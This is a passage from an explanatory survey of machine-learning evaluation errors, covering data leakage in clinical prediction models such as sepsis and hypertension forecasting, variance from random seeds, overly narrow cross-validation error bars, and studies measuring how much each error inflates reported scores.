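The critics asked for the AUC with the leak removed, but the corresponding author did not respond to the journal's invitation to reply, so that figure is unknown. The drugs probably don't explain all of the model's performance. Age is a strong and legitimate predictor, and 89% of the people in the model's lowest-risk group were under 35. Among people aged 65 and over, the AUC was 0.744. Some of the drugs also treat other conditions, such as heart failure in the case of lisinopril, so a prescription does not always mean high blood pressure.

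Deleting the drug columns would fix only part of the problem. Patients already under treatment would still count as new cases, and the model could recognize some of them by their frequent visits and tests. Excluding these patients from the study would fix that. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* instead uses drug records to identify cases, counting a man as a case when pharmacy data show him receiving a blood-pressure drug. Its models had an AUC of about 0.77 among 13,519 men. That figure doesn't show how well the Maine model would perform without leakage, because the Australian study looked ten years ahead and included only men.

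### Legitimate for diagnosis, illegitimate for forecasting

Doctors check for chronic kidney disease mainly by measuring albumin in the urine and creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. A current creatinine level is a proper input for a model that detects people who have the disease now, but not for one that claims to predict the disease a year ahead, if the level comes from the blood test that led to the diagnosis. A level measured while the person was still healthy would be fine, though the column has the same name in all three cases.

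Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, applied this distinction to 169 studies. They counted a study as forecasting only if it had an identifiable starting date, inputs available by then, a later outcome and a meaningful period in between. Using the word "prediction" or a neural network designed for time series was not enough. By this standard, 122 studies detected disease that was already present, 46 made some kind of forecast, and one was ambiguous. Scores near 100% were concentrated among the studies that detected existing disease.

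Sepsis is a harder case, because suspicion, treatment and formal diagnosis may be only hours apart. Epic Systems, which sells record software to hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018 that used antibiotics as a predictor. Antibiotic orders are already recorded when the model runs, often before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. They are useful for confirming a diagnosis or counting a hospital's cases. But doctors often order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so an early warning based on the order repeats what they already suspect.

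Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much this mattered in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). The model's AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, but some of those predictions came after doctors had recognized the sepsis. Without those late predictions, the AUC was 0.47, no better than guessing. When the cutoff was the order for a blood culture, a test for bacteria, the figure was 53% (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). Epic's spokesperson responded that other organizations had studied the same model in different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). Both could be true, since an alert that confirms a doctor's suspicion can still speed up treatment.

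Epic revised the model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It was only slightly lower, 0.80 to 0.90, for predictions made before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (used to judge how severe an infection is). The new model therefore seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions.

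Even so, the label depends partly on doctors' decisions. This study's criteria count an infection as suspected only when a doctor has ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose infection nobody noticed cannot be a case. The result can also depend on which order marks the start of suspicion. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cutting off predictions at the orders for cultures and antibiotics did not lower the AUC under the same criteria, but cutting them off at the first lactate order reduced it to 0.75.

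### Why code alone cannot settle it

The code that selects the inputs looks the same in a sound study and a leaky one:

```python
X = records.drop(columns=["new_diagnosis"])
y = records["new_diagnosis"]
```

These lines don't show whether the remaining columns include a drug for the condition, or whether a clerk filled one in after the patient went home. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* covers three kinds of leak: test rows that get into training, repeated use of the test set, and preprocessing on all the rows. A program can look for these by checking the order of operations. To judge whether a column gives away the answer, it would also need to know what the column means and when someone filled it in.

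Statistics can raise a suspicion. A simple table of scores against labels exposed the autism rule, and the drugs were at the top of a ranking that Ye and colleagues published. But a legitimate predictor can also be very strong, and a leak as minor as the corneal injury would not stand out. The list of inputs therefore has to be read by someone who knows what they mean, such as what lisinopril is prescribed for.

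Dates in the data can mislead as well. Hospital records often flag which diagnoses were present on admission, and a team might keep only those. But coders add the flag after assigning the codes, so it records a later judgment about the first day. The codes may also be unreliable. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* warns that some refer to conditions doctors considered before settling on a diagnosis.

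Ramadan and colleagues advise teams to first choose the moment of prediction, then work out with clinicians and data staff whether each value was known by then. They recommend using the time when the record system stored each value. MIMIC has no such times for its diagnosis codes and keeps only the final version of each list, so a team using it cannot tell which codes a doctor could have seen during the stay. Codes from a patient's earlier stays are safer, provided nobody changed them later in a billing dispute.

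## How much do results change with the random seed, and what does a missing seed hide?

Training a model involves chance at several points, so the same program can give different scores on the same data. The difference is sometimes a few hundredths of a point and sometimes enough to reverse a paper's conclusion. Readers can judge its size only if the researchers ran the program several times and reported the spread.

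### Where randomness enters

| Source | What changes from run to run | What controls it in Python |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Which rows train the model and which test it | `random_state` in `train_test_split` or a shuffled `KFold` |
| Initial weights | Where a neural network's training starts | `torch.manual_seed` |
| Row order | Which rows the network learns from together at each step | `torch.manual_seed` |
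| Dropout | Which units the program switches off at each step to discourage memorizing | `torch.manual_seed` |
| Random forests | Which rows and features each tree gets | `random_state` of the model |
| Hyperparameter search | Which settings a random search tries | `random_state` of the search |
| Parallel hardware | The order in which processors add up numbers | A deterministic mode, only partly |

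How much the seed matters depends on the kind of model. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, point out that logistic regression and support vector machines train the same way every time once the training rows are fixed. Random forests depend on the seed, and neural networks depend on it in several places.

A typical Python project uses several random generators, and each needs its own seed:

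```python
train_rows, test_rows = train_test_split(rows, test_size=0.2,

random_state=0)

def run(seed):
    random.seed(seed)         # Python's own generator
    np.random.seed(seed)      # NumPy, and scikit-learn by default
    torch.manual_seed(seed)   # PyTorch: weights, row order, dropout
    torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)
    model = train(train_rows)
    return accuracy(model, test_rows)

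scores = [run(seed) for seed in range(5)]
print(np.mean(scores), np.std(scores, ddof=1))
```

The split has its own seed here, so the team can retrain repeatedly on the same rows. Python also changes the order of strings in a set each time it starts, unless the environment variable `PYTHONHASHSEED` is set beforehand. A program that numbers its categories by looping over a set can therefore order its columns differently in each run, even with all the seeds above in place.

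A random seed does not control the order in which a computer adds numbers, and that order can change the result because computers round after each addition. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers in parallel and may not add them in the same order each time. Training repeats such sums millions of times, and a difference in the last decimal place can grow until the final models differ. PyTorch's deterministic mode avoids operations that vary in this way, but it is usually slower.

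Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, notes that TensorFlow has a history of giving different results from the same seed, especially on GPUs. Yuan and Zobel cite experiments by Hill and colleagues, who got identical results on one machine by fixing the seed and every other random component, but could not reproduce them on another machine. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studied such sources of variation one at a time instead of attributing them all to the seed. A team that wants others to regenerate its exact figures has to record the library versions and hardware along with the seed.

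### No seed, one seed and the best seed

Suppose a team records no seed and reports 81% accuracy, and a reader's rerun gives 79%. The gap could come from chance, a newer library version or a mistake in the paper, and the reader cannot tell which. Nobody can reconstruct the original test set to check whether any of its patients were also in the training set. Saving the row numbers of each set is safer than saving the seed, because a later library version may produce a different split from the same seed.

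An unseeded split can also cause leakage. Suppose a program trains a model on a random 80% of the rows and saves it. If a later run loads that model and tests it on a new random 20% of the rows, the model will have trained on 80% of those test rows, on average.

A fixed seed lets others reproduce a score, but that score still comes from a single random run, and picking the best of many runs by test score is test-set selection. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found that reporting the best of ten seeds added 0.045 to the AUC on average. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, argues that researchers can also search through seeds without meaning to when they repeatedly adjust a model and keep whatever scores higher, because each adjustment leads to a new random run. Conference reviewers then add a second round of selection when they prefer the papers with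 the highest scores.

Researchers disagree about choosing a seed by its validation score. Bethard considers this safe and even advisable, because the seed is a hyperparameter like any other and an unlucky one understates what a network can do. Yuan and Zobel reject the practice. Whether it is sound depends on what the team claims from the result. A team that needs one model to use can train ten with different seeds, keep the one with the best validation score and measure it once on the test set. The test score is then a fair estimate of the chosen model's performance, but a poor guide to what another team would get from one run of the same method.

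Choosing a seed also helps only if its advantage carries over to new data. In a 2023 study of image classifiers by Keller Jordan, the correlation between a seed's accuracy on one set of test data and on another was only 3.1%, so the high-scoring seeds had mostly done well on particular images by chance. Choosing a seed makes more sense when some training runs fail outright, since a failed run does badly on any data.

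### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two methods are equally good and the accuracy of each varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If a team runs each method once, both scores are noisy, and the variance of their difference is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The standard deviation of the difference is therefore 0.71 points, more than that of either score. With k runs of each method, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

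0.5 × √(2/k)

which is 0.32 points for five runs. The table shows how often chance alone would separate the two methods.

| Runs of each method | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of a gap of 0.5 points or more | Chance of a gap of 1 point or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 48% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 22% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.32 | 11% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 2.5% | under 0.1% |

If each method is run only once, a new method that is no better than the old one will appear at least half a point ahead in about a quarter of comparisons. Giving both methods the same seed does little to prevent this, because the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in different networks. Testing both on the same rows helps more, because a hard row tends to lower both scores.

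A team can also work backwards from the smallest improvement it cares about. To detect a true difference Δ with 90% probability, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, it needs about

n = 2 × ( (1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ )²

runs of each method, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ at 0.5, a difference of one point takes about six runs of each method and a difference of half a point takes 21.

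In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe training large language models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks comparing training data and recipes based on single runs. They then retrained one configuration, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 model, with three different seeds and nothing else changed. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same questions. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured, and they abandoned five conclusions they had already written down.

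The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs of each configuration, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40, which was more than they could run. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. One accuracy effect, a difference of 6.9 points between two kinds of recipe, was still supported because the comparison used 15 separately trained models.

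### How large the spread is

The problem became well known through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to control something, such as a simulated robot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running animal called HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, and the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and the paper shows only one, so the experiment shows that such a gap can occur but not how often.

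They also found that the choice of implementation changed results more than the seed did, and reporting the seed does not capture this difference. Three published implementations of the same algorithm, run with the same settings, had average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah.

Picard trained a small image-classification network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, at 30 seconds a run. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points and a range of 89.01% to 90.83%. For a reader with one published score, the standard deviation is more useful than the range, because the range depends on the number of runs. The best of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically almost four standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.9 points here, and Picard's best seed was 0.8 points above.

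On ImageNet, with 50 seeds for each of three pretrained networks, the standard deviation in accuracy was about 0.1 points, and the best and worst seeds differed by about 0.5. Picard notes that computer-vision researchers widely regard a gain of half a point on ImageNet as significant. His ImageNet figures probably understate the variation, because every run started from the same pretrained weights except in the last layer. His CIFAR-10 networks, though, were only about as accurate as the best of 2016, and the spread may be smaller in more accurate ones.

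Yuan and Zobel found much larger swings in text classification. They trained nine kinds of model with 100 seeds each on up to three tasks: judging the tone of financial news, detecting fake news and answering yes-or-no questions. They also resampled the test rows 100 times, to see how much the scores depended on which rows happened to be in the test set. These are the standard deviations of the F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for some of the models:

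| Task | Model | Resampling the test rows | Changing the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | Support vector machine | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| | Random forest | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| | BERT | 0.006 | 0.111 |
| | XLNet | 0.014 | 0.209 |
| Yes-or-no questions | BART | 0.009 | 0.210 |
| | T5 | 0.012 | 0.020 |

The last four are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Across the three tasks, the standard deviation between seeds exceeded 0.07 in nine of the 11 transformer cases. Researchers have treated gains of less than 0.02 as evidence that one transformer is better than another.

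Failed training runs probably account for much of this. BART answered 60% of the questions correctly in the resampling experiment, about what a model would get by always saying yes, but averaged 70% over the 100 seeds. A mixture of runs that learned the task and runs that learned nothing would produce such a wide spread. Yuan and Zobel did not tune the transformers separately for each task. They argue that objecting to this makes sense only if choosing a seed after the fact is acceptable, but other settings matter too, and a different learning rate might have prevented the failures. Bethard mentions changes to the optimizer as one proposed fix for sensitivity to the seed.

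The spread also depends on what the team measures. In the Greek experiment, all three models reasoned in Greek at similar length, 132 to 152 words, but their accuracy differed by up to 7.7 points. Part of that difference came from formatting, because the weakest model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) found that accuracy was steady across seeds but certified robustness was not. Certified robustness is the share of test inputs for which a program can prove that no small change, up to a fixed size, would alter the model's answer. Le and Cao trained ten handwritten-digit classifiers that differed only in their seeds, and ran the proof program on the same 100 images for each. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.057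 points for accuracy and 28.9 points for certified robustness, which averaged 54.3%.

They also surveyed 11 papers that claimed improvements in certified robustness. The largest gain in each paper was between 2 and 10 points, and none reported a confidence interval. On a second dataset, photographs of the surface of Mars that may show frost, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points, which was also larger than any of the 11 gains.

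Three features of the experiment exaggerate the contrast. Le and Cao stopped training each digit network when it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set, which forces the accuracies together. The 28.9 is the highest of three figures, one for each size of change they tried, and the others were 22.3 and 20.5. They also trained their networks in the ordinary way, while many of the surveyed papers use training methods designed to make such proofs succeed, and the spread could be smaller under those methods. Even so, a spread of 20 points is a good reason to distrust a five-point gain from single runs.

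Le and Cao's results on lucky seeds differed from Jordan's. They measured each digit network's robustness on two halves of the 100 images, and the correlation between the halves was at least 96.6%, so some networks really were more robust than others. On the Mars photographs, the correlation was as low as 31.1%.

Seeds can also change conclusions about whether a treatment works. Some medical studies use machine learning to adjust for differences between treated and untreated patients before estimating a treatment's effect. Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, describe a hypothetical statistician who finds no effect, sets a new seed, finds a significant effect and submits the second result. They simulated one dataset of 100 patients and estimated the same treatment effect with 1,000 seeds. With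 a common two-fold procedure, 90.5% of pairs of seeds gave estimates more than one percentage point apart. They cut this share to about 1% by averaging models fitted to many random subsets of the patients, adding subsets until the estimate settled. This typically took 396 subsets and 20 seconds of computing.

### What changing only the seed leaves out

Retraining a network with five seeds on one fixed split measures only part of the uncertainty. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, on five tasks involving images, text and molecules. Resampling the data caused the most variance in scores. Changing the initial weights usually caused less than half as much. Changing the row order or repeating the whole hyperparameter search caused about as much variance as changing the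 weights.

Runs that share a split and a set of hyperparameters also share whatever luck came with them. If the score of a single run has variance σ² and the scores of any two runs have correlation ρ, the average of k runs has variance

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ²

As the number of runs grows, the variance of their average approaches ρσ², where σ is the standard deviation of a single run and ρ is the correlation between runs. With σ at 0.5 points and ρ at 0.3, the standard deviation of the average never falls below 0.27 points, however many seeds the team tries.

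Bouthillier and colleagues compared reusing one hyperparameter search across all runs with an ideal approach that repeats the search and everything else for each run. When they reused the search and changed only the initial weights, 100 runs were no more precise than two ideal runs in any task. When they also changed the split and the row order, the runs were as precise as between two and 100 ideal runs, depending on the task. This took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 for the ideal approach.

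They then simulated how often common ways of comparing methods go wrong. When they compared one run of each method and accepted a gain as large as the average published one, they declared a winner between equal methods (a false alarm) about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold cut false alarms to under 5% but missed about 90% of real improvements, because many real gains are smaller than the threshold. Their own rule compares the two methods on the same resampled data and counts how often the new one wins. It accepts the new method if its share of wins is reliably above one half and plausibly at least three quarters. This rule gave false alarms about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of real improvements.

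### How often papers report seeds

Bethard searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of papers on language processing, for articles that mention both "neural network" and "random seed", and classified the 85 relevant ones by their main use of seeds:

| Use of the random seed | Papers | Bethard's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed seed | 24 | Risky |
| Several seeds, to compare methods | 24 | Risky |
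| Choosing a model | 12 | Safe |
| Combining several models into one | 13 | Safe |
| Measuring sensitivity to the seed | 12 | Safe |

More than half of the papers fall in Bethard's "risky" group, which includes two practices that should be treated differently. Using one fixed seed hides the spread of results, while comparing methods over several seeds, as Henderson and colleagues and Picard recommend, shows some of it. Bethard objects to the second practice because he thinks the other hyperparameters should vary too, much as Bouthillier and colleagues found. Risky uses did not become rarer between 2015 and 2021. The count of single-seed papers is probably too low, because the search could not find papers that never mention a seed, and most of those probably used one run.

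Smaller counts show a similar pattern. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper reviewed by Henderson and colleagues, including their own, used five seeds or fewer. Some of those papers averaged only the best few of their runs. Yuan and Zobel found no tests of different seeds in the papers on which they based their experiments. They also cite a study of 114 machine-learning repositories that checked whether the software's tests still pass when the seed changes. None of these counts comes from a random sample of papers, and most concern neural networks, so they provide little evidence about seeds in, for example, medical studies that use random forests.

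### Why error bars from cross-validation are too narrow

Many papers that use cross-validation report an error bar, usually the standard deviation of the fold scores divided by the square root of the number of folds. This formula assumes the scores are independent, but in five-fold cross-validation any two training sets share three quarters of their rows. If the sample happens to contain some misleading patients, they affect all five scores.

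Suppose each of K fold scores has variance v and each pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

v × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

Suppose each fold's score has variance v and any two folds' scores have correlation ρ. The sample variance of the K scores is then v(1 − ρ) on average, because anything that moves all the scores together cancels out of their differences. Dividing it by K to estimate the variance of the mean score therefore gives v(1 − ρ)/K. With five folds and ρ at 0.3, the estimate is 0.14v but the true variance is 0.44v, so the error bar should be almost 1.8 times as wide.

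A team cannot estimate ρ from its fold scores, because a large v with a large ρ can produce the same differences between scores as a small v with no correlation. In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved the more general result that no formula applied to the results of one cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of its variance for every data distribution.

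More computation can correct intervals that are too narrow. Bates and colleagues calculated that the intervals in their simulation needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss the true error as rarely as intended. Their method runs a second cross-validation inside each training portion and compares its estimate with the error on the fold left out, which shows how far off a cross-validation estimate tends to be. They call this nested cross-validation, a name also used for a method of tuning hyperparameters, but theirs measures uncertainty.

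Roth checked the usual method on 2,047 public datasets and found that its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 55% of the time. Correlation between folds is one reason. Another is that the method multiplies the standard error by 1.96, which suits large samples. With five scores, that would reduce coverage to about 88% even if the scores were independent. Leaving out the division by the square root of the number of folds, which makes the interval more than twice as wide with five folds, raised coverage to about 87%.

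*Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024), a benchmark of interval methods, gives a less pessimistic assessment of ordinary cross-validation intervals, finding their coverage generally good but somewhat too low. For decision trees, coverage fell as the number of folds rose and was worst for leave-one-out cross-validation. Bates and colleagues' method gave good coverage with slightly wide intervals, but the benchmark applied it only to datasets of 100 or 500 rows.

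## How much does each error inflate the score?

The figures in the earlier sections come from different data for each error, so they are hard to compare. When a brain-scan network scores 94% with a leaky split and 66% with a proper one, the gap depends on the scans and the network as well as the error. To compare the errors directly, several researchers have made them on purpose, one at a time, with the same data and models.

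### One error at a time on 2,047 datasets

Roth ran the largest comparison, on 2,047 public datasets with two-class outcomes. The median dataset has 1,901 rows and 18 features. On each dataset, Roth ran a correct five-fold cross-validation and then a version with one error, using the same folds and seed. The inflation is the difference between the two AUCs. Most of the experiments used logistic regression and random forests.

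Roth also compared pairs of correct workflows that differed only in their seeds. Random forest scores typically differed by about 0.003, so Roth treats smaller differences as noise.

| Error | Average AUC inflation | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling on all rows | 0.000 | 2,047 |
| Principal components from all rows | 0.001 | 1,930 |
| Scaling, encoding and principal components together | −0.007 | 2,047 |
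| Feature selection on all rows, fewer features than rows | 0.001 | 72 |
| Feature selection on all rows, more than one feature per ten rows | 0.018 | 49 |
| Stopping training by the test score | 0.008 | 2,047 |
| Target encoding on all rows | 0.021 | 1,208 |
| Shuffling data that have a time order | 0.023 | 14 |
| Reporting the best of ten configurations on the test set | 0.040 | 2,047 |

None of the label-free steps raised the AUC by as much as 0.005. Feature selection barely raised it on typical tables, but raised it by up to 0.10 on some datasets with about as many features as rows. The 2002 gene-expression data had at least 30 genes per sample, so their larger bias is expected.

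The estimate for temporal leakage is based on little data. Walk-forward testing trains its early folds on fewer rows than shuffled cross-validation does, which can lower the score even without leakage. To account for this, Roth compared it with a shuffled test that used equally small training sets. The shuffled score was higher by 0.023 on average, but in only 8 of the 14 datasets. On a dataset of credit card transactions, the gap was 0.12 for a sample of 20,000 rows and 0.013 for the full 284,000. On 92 series of currency prices, where old patterns should be of no use, Roth found a gap of −0.006.

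Roth then made four errors at once: scaling on all rows, selecting features on all rows, copying test rows into the training set, and choosing settings on the test set. The median combined inflation was only 3% of the sum of the inflations from each error alone. Roth's explanation is that the largest error limits the total and the others add little. But the largest of four inflations is at least a quarter of their sum, so if that were the whole explanation, the combined figure would be at least 25%. Something else in the experiment must have lowered it, so the result is poor evidence of how errors add up in practice.

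### Choosing among models

Only part of the 0.040 gain from choosing among ten configurations is inflation. Roth drew the configurations from a pool of nine random forests, five logistic regressions and five decision trees. The leaky workflow reported the configuration with the best test score out of ten, while the clean workflow reported one picked at random. A random forest usually predicts better than a single decision tree on new data as well as on the test set, so some of the gain comes from picking a better model.

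Roth acknowledges this and tries to separate the gain due to chance from the gain due to real differences between algorithms. With 100,000 rows, chance has little effect on a score, yet choosing among ten configurations still added 0.035, which Roth counts as a real difference. For datasets of about 1,900 rows, Roth attributes about 90% of the gain to chance. That estimate measures chance by the gain from picking the best of ten seeds, assuming that all seeds of one algorithm are equally good.

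Roth measured the effect of picking seeds in two experiments and got different answers. One gave the 0.045 quoted in the section on seeds. The other gave 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression, which produces the same model with every seed. Roth doesn't reconcile the two results.

The second experiment is easier to believe, because its results follow the formula for the best of K equally good scores, s × m_K. A standard deviation between seeds of s = 0.0105 reproduces every figure:

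| Seeds tried | Inflation measured by Roth | s × m_K |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

A gain of 0.045 from ten seeds would need a standard deviation of 0.029, almost three times as large. If 0.016 is the right measure of chance, only about 40% of the 0.040 is inflation.

Two other results suggest that Roth's clean and leaky workflows differ in more than the error. With one configuration there is nothing to choose, so the average difference should be zero, but it was −0.021, about 25 standard errors away. Roth attributes this to the noise of a single test score, but noise would average out over 2,047 datasets. In a separate experiment on choosing among algorithms, the inflation was 0.013 whether there were one, five or eleven candidates, although there should be none with one candidate. Roth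 split the datasets in half and found the same effects in both halves, but a flaw in the comparison would also show up in both.

Measuring the inflation directly requires scoring the chosen model on rows that weren't used to choose it. Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, did this for 32 datasets of features computed from medical scans. Demircioğlu used five-fold cross-validation on half of each dataset to choose a feature-selection method, a classifier and its settings, then tested the chosen model on the other half. The chosen model's AUC averaged 0.754 in cross-validation and 0.662 on the test set, an inflation of 0.092. Repeating the cross-validation five times with different folds reduced the inflation to 0.062, and nested cross-validation removed it.

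Demircioğlu then repeated the experiment on 110 of the general-purpose datasets that Wainer and Cawley had used. Plain cross-validation inflated the score by 0.008, compared with up to 0.128 on the scans. The general-purpose datasets have few features and a much stronger signal, with an average AUC of 0.89 compared with 0.66 for the scans.

For ordinary tabular data, 0.008 is a better estimate than Roth's 0.040 of how much a team inflates its result by reporting the same score it used to choose a model. The inflation may be larger if the team chooses on one small test set, because that score varies more than a cross-validated score, which uses every row.

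### A smaller benchmark with added noise columns

In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Ankit Sharma tested five errors on six public and two synthetic datasets, using logistic regression, a nearest-neighbor classifier and a random forest. Sharma paired each leaky run with a clean run on the same split, for 600 pairs in all.

| Error | Average AUC inflation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Target encoding on all rows | 0.024 | 0.006 to 0.049 |
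| Feature selection on all rows | 0.019 | 0.006 to 0.034 |
| Copying 20% of the test rows into the training set | 0.015 | 0.004 to 0.028 |
| Scaling on all rows | 0.000 | −0.001 to 0.000 |
| Filling gaps with medians of all rows | −0.001 | −0.003 to 0.000 |

The figures for target encoding and feature selection are close to Roth's, but this is partly a coincidence. Sharma added a made-up category to each dataset to test target encoding and at least 150 columns of random numbers to test feature selection, and the size of the inflation depends on these additions. The made-up category had about five rows per value. When Sharma varied that number for logistic regression, the inflation was 0.059 with two rows per value, 0.029 with five, 0.012 with ten and 0.006 with fifty. This is the pattern to expect from the postcode example in the section on data preparation.

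The comparison is still useful because every error was tested on the same models and splits. Its results match Roth's finding that steps using test labels or test rows inflate the score, while scaling has almost no effect.

### Leaks in brain-connectivity studies

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, studied data with far more features than people. Each participant's scan gives a measure of how closely activity in every pair of 268 brain regions is linked, which makes 35,778 features. From these, a linear model predicted age, attention problems and the score on a reasoning test. Rosenblatt and colleagues measured success by the correlation r between predicted and true values, so the figures are not on the same scale as AUC. These are the changes in one dataset of about 400 to 600 children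 and young people:

| | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean r | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Feature selection on all participants | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| 20% of participants entered twice | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Relatives on both sides of the split | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Covariate regression on all participants | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Leaky feature selection raised the correlation for attention problems to 0.48, although the clean model could not predict them at all. It had little effect on age, which the clean model already predicted well.

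Having relatives in both the training and test sets raised r only slightly, partly because most participants had no relatives in the study. When Rosenblatt and colleagues used only 563 pairs of twins from a larger dataset, splitting twins between the training and test sets added 0.04 to r for age and 0.02 for the other two outcomes. Correcting for differences between scanning sites on all the data, including the test set, changed r by at most 0.01. They warn that this leak could be large if a study scanned its patients at one site and its healthy volunteers at another.

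Covariate regression removes the part of each feature that a side variable, such as sex, can explain. Doing it on the whole sample, including the test rows, lowered the scores. One likely reason is that the correction makes each feature exactly uncorrelated with the side variable over the whole sample. If a small positive correlation remains by chance among the training rows, a negative one must remain among the test rows, so a model that learns the training correlation will be wrong on the test rows. A team that makes this mistake might discard a method that works.

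A leak can also change the weights a model gives to brain connections. Rosenblatt and colleagues compared these weights in clean and leaky models. When feature selection leaked, the correlation between the two sets of weights was 0.39 to 0.72. Splitting families between training and test data barely changed the scores, but the correlation was 0.79 to 0.94. A leak could therefore affect a study's findings about which connections matter even when its score is nearly right.

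### How the number of rows changes the damage

Roth measured the effect of sample size by drawing subsets from the same datasets. The figures for samples of up to 2,000 rows come from 239 datasets (206 for oversampling), and those for larger samples come from 152 larger datasets.

| Rows | Oversampling before the split | Best of ten seeds | Best of ten configurations | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
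| 50 | 0.247 | 0.137 | 0.115 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 0.177 | 0.084 | 0.068 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.079 | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.001 |
| 2,000 | 0.069 | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 | not measured | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.000 |
| 10,000 | not measured | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.000 |

At 50 rows, every error except scaling inflates the score enough to make a weak model look useful. Roth concludes from the column on seeds that seed inflation vanishes by 5,000 rows. But if it shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rows, as it should under Roth's theory, it would fall only from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to about 0.037 at 5,000. The datasets also change at that point, which probably explains part of the sudden fall. The experiment did not include neural networks, and some of the text classifiers in the section on seeds varied far more between seeds than random forests do.

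Roth also fitted one statistical model to seven of the experiments and concluded that dataset size explains almost none of the inflation once the type of error is known. But in the table, inflation from oversampling fell by almost three quarters as the datasets grew. The model has one slope for all seven errors, so it averages the errors whose inflation shrinks with more rows and those whose inflation doesn't. The table is better evidence because it shows results for the same datasets as they grow, at least up to 2,000 rows.

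Adding rows does not always reduce the inflation from oversampling before the split. Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, applied SMOTE before the split to random data with no signal and found that the inflation was largely independent of the number of rows. The AUC instead rose by about 0.10 for each unit increase in the ratio of common to rare cases. Vandewiele and colleagues had similarly reached an AUC of 0.95 on 10,000 rows of noise.

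The results probably differ because Roth's datasets contain real patterns. As the training set grows, the clean model learns these patterns and its score rises, so the leak can add less. On noise, the clean AUC stays at 0.5 no matter how many rows there are. Large samples therefore protect a study least when its features have no real connection to the outcome.

On 15 real radiomics datasets, oversampling before splitting the data raised the AUC by up to 0.34. Undersampling, which deletes common-class rows instead of adding rare ones, raised it by at most 0.042. It creates no copies or blends of rows that could end up on the other side of the split.

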